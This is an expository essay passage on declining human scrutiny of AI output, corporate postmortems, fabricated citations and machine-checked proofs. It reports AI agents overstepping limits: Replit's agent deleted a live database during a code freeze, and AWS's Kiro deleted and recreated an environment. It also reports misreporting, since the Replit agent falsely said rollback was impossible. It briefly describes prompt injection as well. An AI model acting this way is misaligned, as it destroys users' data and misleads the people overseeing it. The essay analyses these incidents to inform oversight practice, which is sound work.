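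In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a time limit. AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI.

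Research on advice measures such reliance by how far people move towards the advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI say 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That weight is generally sensible when the advice is independent and well intended. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own, so the average expert wasn't following it blindly. Relying on the AI more under time pressure could also be reasonable, because the experts' own estimates got worse when they had to hurry. The 7% of cases in which the expert gave up a right answer are better evidence of bias.

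Results from real clinics are less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with the consultation, and did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. But if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, the notes would look alike whether or not physicians had copied from it. Unlike the laboratory studies, the trial didn't include planted errors, so it provides little evidence about whether physicians would have caught them.

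These experiments show that experts often follow wrong advice from a machine, and experience reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. They don't show how fast attention declines, because most lasted one or two sessions. The planted errors were also far more common than errors from a good coding agent, and people may become even less watchful when errors are rare.

### When a whole team relaxes its standards

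Organisations, like individuals, can get used to risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but managers came to treat it as acceptable because those shuttles had returned safely. The 24 earlier flights were not strong evidence of safety, since Laplace's rule still gives about a 4% chance of losing the next one.

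The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) discusses. The concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and a model follows them. An organisation that gives an AI tool access to private data without proper safeguards will usually suffer no consequences. Each uneventful month makes the safeguards seem less necessary. Willison wonders whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious, well-publicised harm.

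The same thing can happen to a team's rule that somebody must read every AI-written change. On a busy afternoon, a developer approves a change without reading it because the tests have passed, and nothing breaks. Colleagues notice and do the same. A new employee who joins six months later learns from watching them that passing tests are enough. In Cialdini and colleagues' terms, the descriptive norm has changed, but the written rule still states the old injunctive norm.

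Scrutiny may be falling in a similar way inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam was describing a loss of ownership over research rather than recommending the practice, so the older expectation that researchers read the code evidently still had some influence.

Vaughan's idea helps explain how a team can abandon a rule without ever deciding to, but it is less useful for judging whether the rule was still needed. A team that stops reading low-risk changes after measuring how often they fail has changed its standard for a good reason. A standard that falls without any measurement, or that people reinterpret after each near miss, is a warning sign.

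### Telling the explanations apart

Habituation, workload and calibrated trust can all lead reviewers to approve more and comment less, but scrutiny should fall and recover at different times depending on which is the cause.

| | Habituation | Workload | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny falls with | The number of similar changes reviewed | The length of the queue | Evidence that the agent makes fewer errors |
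| Changes affected | Repetitive ones, including risky ones | All kinds, including human-written ones | Kinds that the agent handles reliably |
| In a quiet week | Scrutiny stays low | Scrutiny recovers | Scrutiny stays low |
| After an update to the agent | Little changes | Little changes | Scrutiny rises until a new record builds up |
| Faults that reach users | Increase | Increase at busy times | Stay low |

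Workload alone doesn't explain what Yu and colleagues found, because a reviewer with too much to read should have become more lenient towards human-written changes as well. Their results fit both habituation and calibrated trust. In the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, comments per line fell on changes with and without detected AI, which fits workload better. The two studies cover different projects and months, so both explanations could be right. The medical experiments show that people sometimes trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies, but not how often this happens in code review.

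Researchers could plant known faults in a random sample of changes and record who catches them. This would show whether scrutiny falls with experience or with the length of the queue. It would not by itself distinguish habituation from calibrated trust, because a reviewer who checks less for good reason will also miss more planted faults. To tell them apart, researchers would need an independent estimate of how many real faults the agent was producing at the time. If reviewers caught fewer planted faults while the agent's real fault rate stayed the same, calibrated trust could not explain the decline.

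The explanation matters when a team chooses a remedy. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval trends next to data on later defects. Rotation could help with habituation, but it leaves the total reading unchanged and may replace people who have learned where an agent tends to fail. Data on later defects would be useful in all three cases, since a reviewer's record of clean reviews leaves out every fault they missed.

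## How organisations change their checks after an incident

Organisations that have let their checks weaken over months can tighten them within days once a failure becomes public. Software companies usually decide which checks to tighten by writing a postmortem, which describes the incident, its causes and the changes that should prevent another. Consulting firms and government departments do much the same through letters, internal reviews and new contract terms.

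In a postmortem, an organisation describes what happened, picks one or more causes, and lists required changes. Suppose a coding agent deletes a table of customer records after an engineer approved its plan without reading it. The agent misread an instruction, the engineer didn't look, the engineer's account had permission to delete live data, and nobody had tested the backup. Each of these causes leads to a different rule. If the company focuses on the tool, it replaces or restricts it. If it focuses on the engineer, it reminds everyone to read plans before approving them. If it focuses on the permission, it bars agents from touching live data, regardless of who approves the plan. If it focuses on the backup, it accepts that deletions will happen and prepares to undo them.

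The writer's choice of what to change is partly non-technical. The writer may want to protect a colleague, a product or a legal position, and telling engineers to be careful is much easier than rebuilding a system. People who had nothing to do with the incident must then follow the change, so one accident can produce a norm for a whole company.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds applications from a user's descriptions. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). He later said that the data was real but belonged to a demonstration app, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

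At the time, Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live application, so a mistake made while experimenting could destroy live data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", treating the agent's access as the cause rather than the user's reliance on a typed instruction. Over the weekend, his engineers began separating development databases from live ones. They also improved the rollback system and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

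NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to establish what had happened. The company had therefore chosen its main remedy, separating test data from live data, before it finished its analysis. That was reasonable, because programmers were already doing this long before AI agents existed.

Nobody seriously disputes this account, but the agent's own explanation of the deletion is weak evidence. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes screenshots in which the agent's output called its action a "catastrophic error in judgement". There is little reason to trust that explanation, because the agent's message about the rollback was false.

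The agent still cannot modify the live database, according to Replit's documentation. But when a user publishes an app, any structural changes made to the development database with the agent also apply to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. A user who publishes without checking those changes could lose live data.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, one service at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool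 could have caused the same problem. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

These accounts are compatible. Broad permissions are dangerous with an ordinary script too, but a person deleting an environment by hand has a chance to reconsider, and an unsupervised agent removes that chance. AWS responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which fits Amazon's explanation about permissions better than the label "user error". The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

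In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several outages in one week. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for a meeting about the outages mentioned a "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that the note would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents, and Fortune (2026) relays CNBC's report that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

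Amazon published a rebuttal stating that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon responded by updating its internal guidance.

The rebuttal contains at least three possible causes. It describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", attributes the incident to systems that let a user's error spread too far, and mentions the tool's bad advice. A company could respond by correcting the wiki, telling engineers to verify the tool's advice, or limiting the damage that any one change can do. Limiting the damage is the most useful because it also helps with mistakes that don't involve a wiki.

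It is unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect. Managers may have drafted it and then dropped it. Even so, *Developments in Accountable AI*, a page from the Wharton business school, describes extra senior reviews as Amazon's response. Even a mistaken report can spread a norm, since a firm that reads the page could copy a rule that Amazon denies adopting.

### Deloitte's invented references

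In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cost A$439,000, or about US$290,000. It cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported.

Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to Australia's finance department how the errors got in. The client had formally agreed to an AI tool for analysing the system's computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI for two small publishing jobs, shortening the summary of a court case and completing the report's citations in line with a style guide. A model asked to complete a citation may make up whatever is missing.

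Deloitte wrote that its team had been trained to review AI output against the sources, and that their review had corrected some errors but missed others. Three days before the report's date, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with the footnotes and page numbers, nine of them broken links, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The official had noticed even stray spaces in web addresses, but did not ask in the list whether any of the cited works existed.

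Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, exposed the fake references, and a journalist asked the department about them on 22 August. Officials then checked each reference and marked it as accurate or in need of review. They still made mistakes, querying the number of an ombudsman's report in two footnotes but accepting the same number in a third.

Deloitte gave two explanations that call for different remedies. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the output but missed some errors. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter to the employment department (Deloitte, 2025) because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The process needs redesigning if staff followed it and still missed invented books, but if they did not follow it, the firm can keep it and discipline those responsible. In December the partner responsible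 was reportedly leaving, according to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025).

Deloitte had told the finance department that it had informed its client, the employment department, of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the client, replied that nobody had told her department that AI was the cause. In her letter, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), she also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

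After a review directed by its chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the findings were unaffected. According to its covering letter, the new version disclosed the agreed use of AI to analyse code. The letter did not mention disclosing the citation work, which had caused the errors. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Rudge also objected that the new version replaced single fake references with five or more real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not rested on evidence. The replacements don't prove that, since a claim can be right even if its author finds support for it afterwards, but they also don't show what the authors relied on when they wrote the report.

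### Clients write their own rules

Governments that buy consulting work have since changed their contracts. An undated email from Australia's Department of Finance describes new templates for hiring consultants that let an agency either forbid AI or consent to its use. If the agency consents, the supplier may use only approved systems, must check the quality of their output, and must keep detailed records of how they are used. According to the Oberon Review, the government also planned a clause that keeps contractors fully responsible whether or not they use AI, like the open-source policies that hold contributors accountable for their patches.

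The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* describes a similar change in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. On 22 November 2025, the news site reported fake citations in a $1.6 million health report by Deloitte's Canadian firm. Ten days later, the province changed its contract templates. Since January 2026, suppliers have had to declare all intended or potential uses of AI before they can win a contract, and the government may audit that use.

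The province had already faced another scandal that autumn, over AI-generated errors in an education report. Its authors believed the errors entered the text inside government after they submitted their draft, and the government's later statement seemed to confirm this. A rule for suppliers would not have prevented those errors. The province also promised that people would verify its own use of AI, but the change to its contract forms was more concrete.

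Declaring intended uses of AI in advance might not have caught Deloitte's mistake in Australia. The client had assessed the large, planned use of AI, but the mistake came from a formatting job at the end that nobody seems to have thought worth mentioning. Asking for records of actual use is more promising because they can include such late additions.

### Which remedies depend on attention

| Remedy | Example | What people still have to do |
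|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Replit's separate databases | Check structural changes before publishing |
| Second reviewer | AWS's peer review for access to live systems | Examine each request independently |
| Senior sign-off | The rule reported at Amazon, which Amazon denies | Read a growing number of changes |
| Disclosure to clients | Newfoundland and Labrador's forms | Declare every use, and act on what others declare |
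| Quality checks with records | Australia's contract templates | Do the check, and read the records |
| Training | Deloitte's courses before the incident | Remember the lesson on a busy day |

Only restricted permissions work when nobody is paying attention. An agent without access to live data can't damage it, however tired its user is or however many clean runs came before. The restriction limits the damage an error can do, while most of the other remedies try to make people more likely to find the error. Habituation and overwork make people less likely to find errors, but they don't weaken a restriction unless somebody grants an exception, as probably happened with the AWS engineer's broad access.

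Permissions cannot solve every problem. Deloitte's team needed to write footnotes, and access settings cannot distinguish true footnotes from false ones. For that kind of work, organisations have to rely on careful human checking or on software that looks up each reference.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems if the two rely on each other. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 70% of faults. Two who work independently catch 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. But if each relaxes because somebody else is also reading, and catches only 45%, together they catch 1 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 70%, the same as one careful reviewer working alone.

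Another problem with senior sign-off is that senior staff are scarce. If a team makes 40 AI-assisted changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to read properly, two senior engineers need five hours each. If one of them leaves, the other will need ten hours a day and will be tempted to approve changes unread. PC Gamer cites the Financial Times's figure of more than 30,000 layoffs at Amazon since October 2025 and argues that a sign-off rule would add to the work of those who remain.

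Training is the weakest remedy on this evidence, because Deloitte's staff had already received it. It can still help people who don't know that models invent references, and some lawyers claimed in court that they didn't. It does little for a team that knows the risk but thinks formatting citations is too minor a task to cause trouble.

### Whether the new rules lasted or spread

Replit's restriction has the best evidence of having lasted. Replit's documentation describes the restriction and also mentions a change made on 4 December 2025, so the restriction apparently outlasted the publicity by several months. There is no comparable public evidence that AWS's peer review has reduced outages, or that Deloitte's staff now catch more invented references.

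Contract terms on AI use have spread to several governments. Canada's federal procurement department also requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*. Clients have a strong reason to adopt such terms because they pay for the report and suffer if it is wrong. They can also refuse to hire a supplier who won't sign.

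Consulting firms show little sign of having learned from Deloitte's embarrassment. KPMG released a report on AI agents in October 2025, the month of Deloitte's refund (Sherman, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, 2026). It withdrew the report in June 2026 after organisations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service denied its claims about them. EY had withdrawn a report a month earlier, according to Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (2026). In July, four PwC Middle East reports were found to contain false footnotes, one of them with a link ending in ChatGPT's address, according to The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026). In the most recent case, in November, Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) reported as many as 15 fictitious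 citations and case studies in a single Accenture paper.

These cases don't prove that the firms ignored the warning. KPMG had probably done most of the work before the refund, and PwC's reports date from 2024 to 2026. But the cases give other firms little to copy. PwC said that it had quality controls and would update a "limited number" of citations, but Brandsit's *False sources in PwC reports* points out that it did not explain how the errors had passed those controls. Other firms already knew that they should check, and they can't learn which step failed from an apology that doesn't give the cause.

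AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, responded to the scandals over fake citations at Deloitte and KPMG with a checklist for human reviewers. The list includes approved tools, labels on AI-generated material and manual verification of sources. The magazine argues that manual verification would have caught the fake citations. That is probably true, but Deloitte already taught its staff to compare AI output with the sources. A checklist also needs to specify who will have time to do the checks and how anyone will know if reviewers skip them.

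### The failures that nobody hears about

All these incidents became public because somebody outside the organisation could see the failure or somebody inside leaked it. Lemkin posted about his database. Rudge knew the literature that Deloitte had misquoted, and the client's letters became public only because government departments are subject to freedom-of-information law. UBS could recognise a false claim about itself. AWS wrote an internal postmortem about the December outage, but outsiders know of it only through the Financial Times. Outsiders who could spot an error rarely see a consultant's private report to a private company.

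Invented references are easy to expose, so they attract headlines and lead to new contract clauses. Misuse of real sources attracts less notice, and an organisation that finds this kind of error before publication has no reason to announce it. People may therefore learn from postmortems to look for the errors that outsiders can most easily prove, rather than those that do the most harm.

Remedies are also hard to compare when the public hears only about the failures that become scandals. Suppose firms with a second reviewer produce 2,000 faulty drafts a year and catch 90% of them, while firms without one produce 100 and catch none. The first group then releases 200 faulty reports and the second releases 100. If one in ten becomes a scandal, the public hears of 20 failures at firms with second reviewers and 10 at the others. A reader of the news might conclude that second reviewers are useless,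 although they stopped nine out of ten faulty drafts.

Comparing remedies properly would require counts of the errors that organisations caught before anyone outside noticed, and of the documents or changes they checked. The records that Australian agencies can now demand from consultants could supply some of these figures if the consultants note the errors they find and someone adds them up.

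## How references and proofs came to be checked by machine

Checking that a reference exists is one of the easiest checks to automate, because software can search databases of published work for a cited paper in seconds. Researchers and companies have checked the references in millions of papers this way, many of them already peer reviewed. Mathematicians use programs for a much harder job, checking every logical step of a proof.

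### Fabricated references in research papers

NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, assigns three to five expert reviewers to each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and listed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, including 13 in one paper (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). Some references named authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname", which anyone reading the list would have noticed.

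GPTZero's software flags every reference it can't find online. A person then decides whether the reference is fabricated, contains an ordinary mistake, or is real but hard to find. The company defines fabrication broadly. One entry on its list is a real paper cited with two authors missing and one added, an error a careless person could also make.

The company puts its detection rate at 99 out of 100 flawed references. It acknowledges that false alarms are more common than misses, but doesn't give a figure. False alarms matter because fabricated references are rare. Let r be the share of references that are fabricated, s the share of those that the software flags, and f the share of real references that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then:

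**r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)**

Suppose that 0.14% of references are fabricated and that the software flags 99% of the fabricated ones and 2% of the real ones. In a batch of 10,000 references, it would flag about 14 fabricated references and 200 real ones, and somebody would have to sort them. Only 6.5% of the flags would be correct.

Researchers who have sorted flagged citations by hand report similar trouble. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran their own software on 2.2 million citations from AI and security conferences, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people took about a month to check those and found 739 (29%) invalid.

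An automated citation audit can go badly wrong. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew the figure in November, after a reader's question, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The auditing program had read the references from PDF files, where it lost spaces and joined identifiers to the words after them, so real identifiers failed the look-up. It had extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. When İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated, and the program had flagged none of them.

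Nine of the 13 entries mixed details of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking it up would appear to confirm them. Comparing author names exposed only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

GPTZero sells its detector, so it benefits when people think the problem is large. After an earlier audit of papers under review for ICLR 2026, another major AI conference, it began working with the organisers to review future submissions. But its NeurIPS count doesn't look inflated. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), whose software is free, reports at least two likely fabrications in about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025, while GPTZero listed one or more in about one in ninety. In one scan of a whole conference, the free software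 cost about four cents per paper to run. At that rate, checking every paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost roughly $210, not counting the time people spend confirming the results.

### Counting fabrications across whole archives

Nobody can check by hand every reference that software fails to find in a large archive, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured change over time. They searched for 111 million references from four archives and recorded the share they could not match to any known work. Until late 2022, that share was fairly stable and reflected ordinary errors and gaps in the databases. They attribute the increase since then to language models. The method can't show which references are fake, but it counts ordinary errors as fabrications only if those also became more common.

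By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few, which suggests that many authors skipped some checks, not that a few invented everything.

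A Lancet study of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found a steep rise in fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, far fewer than Zhao and colleagues, who estimate about twice that number in August 2025 alone for an overlapping set of papers.

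The likely reason is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number the main biomedical database gives each article. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), this excluded 23% of references. An invented article would usually have no identifier, so the excluded references probably contained most of the fabrications. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how often its flags were right, but not how many fabrications it missed.

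The newest models rarely invent references, so these rates may soon fall. Papers published in early 2026 can't yet show a drop, because researchers probably wrote many of them with older models.

Peer review catches few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the fabrications were still in the published versions. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, which had 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. A paper may have 30 to 50 references, and until recently a reviewer had little reason to suspect that any didn't exist. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the published papers his team flagged for fabricated references remained uncorrected.

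### What conferences and arXiv now require

The main AI conferences hold authors responsible for their references, however they produced them. The NeurIPS 2026 guidelines for datasets and evaluations require authors to verify citations. Under the NeurIPS (2026) main handbook, if an author breaks the code of ethics, the organisers may remove an accepted paper and may inform the author's employer and other conferences. Authors must describe their use of AI only if it is an important or unusual part of the method.

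ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, for the 2027 conference, asks for much more disclosure. Every paper must have a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors must disclose help with work such as hypotheses, experiments and proofs. But the policy only recommends disclosing help with finding literature or formatting references, the uses most likely to produce a fabricated reference. Deloitte's invented references in Australia came from a formatting job of this kind. The organisers can reject a paper without a full review, known as desk rejection, if it contains a substantial falsehood written by a model.

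In 2026, ACL, the leading conference on computational linguistics, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted. Software flagged suspicious references in the final versions, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The rule applied whether a person or a model had invented the reference, so the chairs did not have to prove that anyone had used AI. Authors can resubmit, but only through the normal process.

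The conference had reason to worry about its reputation. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) had reported nearly 300 affected papers at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

Computer scientists disagree about whether one fabricated reference is enough reason to reject a paper. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, asks what such a reference reveals about the rest of the work. A fabricated reference shows that nobody opened the source, but not that the experiments are wrong, and 13 fabrications are much stronger evidence of carelessness than one. Rejection is easier to defend as a deterrent, because authors can check their own references with little effort before submitting, whereas reviewers would have to check those of every paper they receive.

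Conferences also punish reviewers. In 2026 ICML, a third large AI conference, assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned the use of language models in reviewing. The other, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*, let reviewers ask a model about background concepts but not have it summarise the paper. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the organisers desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken rules they had agreed to. This penalty works because most reviewers also want to publish at the conference, whereas open-source maintainers have no similar hold over strangers.

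A missing reference is unusually good evidence because anyone can search for it, whereas software that judges whether AI wrote a text provides only a score. In its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS nonetheless relied on such software to desk-reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total. It asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The organisers ran several analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives, but a wrongly accused author would still find it hard to prove the accusation false. ICLR was more cautious in 2026, using detection software to sort submissions but leaving the decisions to people.

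arXiv has chosen a penalty that affects future work. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a non-existent paper or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. That standard protects authors who made an ordinary mistake. It will also miss many of the mixed references that İlter described, since these resemble real works.

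Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule at scale. Figures from before the ban support them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references got past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. Authors who cited non-existent works on arXiv had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, and about a third had published none, so newer researchers are most at risk. An automatic check at upload would warn them before they broke the rule. Xu and colleagues found that 70.2% of the people they surveyed strongly supported automated checks.

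### From the four-colour theorem to Lean

Long before language models, mathematicians had proofs that referees could not fully check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, which no referee could repeat by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations.

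Georges Gonthier settled the doubts about the four-colour theorem in 2005 with a version of the proof that a proof assistant could check. Hales and a large team did the same for the Kepler conjecture, finishing in 2014 after more than a decade of work.

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, somebody writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Every step must follow from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier result, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). Users have to trust the kernel, but not the person or model that wrote the proof. A reviewer's confidence in a colleague, which matters so much in code review, is therefore irrelevant to whether the steps are valid.

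A proof assistant can also reassure mathematicians about a proof that few people understand. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own results. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team did this without fully understanding the proof.

AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales's formal proof took a decade. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026 and had the proof in Lean a day later. The time people need to understand what a formal theorem says has not fallen nearly as much.

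### What people still have to check

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, explains the problem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the definition as well formed, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but would not warn the user that it isn't Fermat's theorem.

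OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the Lean file did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily think Lean had checked the whole result. Lean does catch errors people overlook, though. The release also included three papers without Lean code that have since been retracted over a sign error.

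Reading the formal statement can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To check that the theorem is stated correctly, somebody would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have read them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. That is reasonable for many errors, because a wrong definition often makes a theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a proof wouldn't reveal an error that makes the theorem too weak, since a weaker theorem is easier to prove.

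A computer checked OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, also examined the proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

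In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues said they had compared the definitions and the problem statement with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and the formal version with the written argument. Only people who already know the subject well can make these comparisons reliably, so a field with few experts may produce formal proofs faster than it can confirm what they prove.

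Somebody also has to run the proof through Lean, which can require expensive hardware. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the work until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a bug in its kernel that could have let through an invalid proof. A tool called Comparator can help guard against such bugs and against proofs of a different theorem from the one intended. It compares the solution with a separate file containing the intended theorem, restricts which axioms the proof may use, and can run a second, independently written kernel. A person still has to check that the file states the intended theorem correctly.

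Proof assistants do not check who deserves credit. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's work did not properly acknowledge the earlier research it relied on. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's September proof that the smooth flow of a fluid can break down when a smooth external force acts on it. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on related equations, and that their accounts of conversations with OpenAI differ from the company's. OpenAI released a Lean version of the fluid proof too, but it could not settle the dispute.

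The Yang–Mills committee also had to decide when others could see the proof. It withheld OpenAI's material while checking it, and some people objected. The members now favour a short, fixed delay so that such material can be published with an account of what it establishes. But they think the physics community should set the policy after an open discussion. Until then, they will release everything they receive, marked as unassessed.

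### Machine checks in law and software

Lawyers and programmers have machine checks too, though none is as reliable as a proof assistant within its own domain.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference look-up in research | Works that do not exist | Real works that don't support the claim |
| Proof assistant | Invalid steps | A theorem other than the one announced |
| Legal citation checker | Invented cases, and invented quotations if it compares the text | Real cases that the brief misdescribes |
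| Software tests | Wrong behaviour in situations the tests cover | Faults in situations nobody thought to test |
| AI code reviewer | Potentially any fault visible in the code | An unknown share of faults, especially where the project's needs aren't written down |

Most of the 21 fabricated quotations in the California case *Noland* were attributed to real decisions, so a tool that only confirmed that each case existed would have passed most of them. The lawyer had run the brief through three other chatbots, but the errors remained. A citation checker searches a legal database, which a chatbot asked to look over a brief may never do, so the chatbot isn't a substitute.

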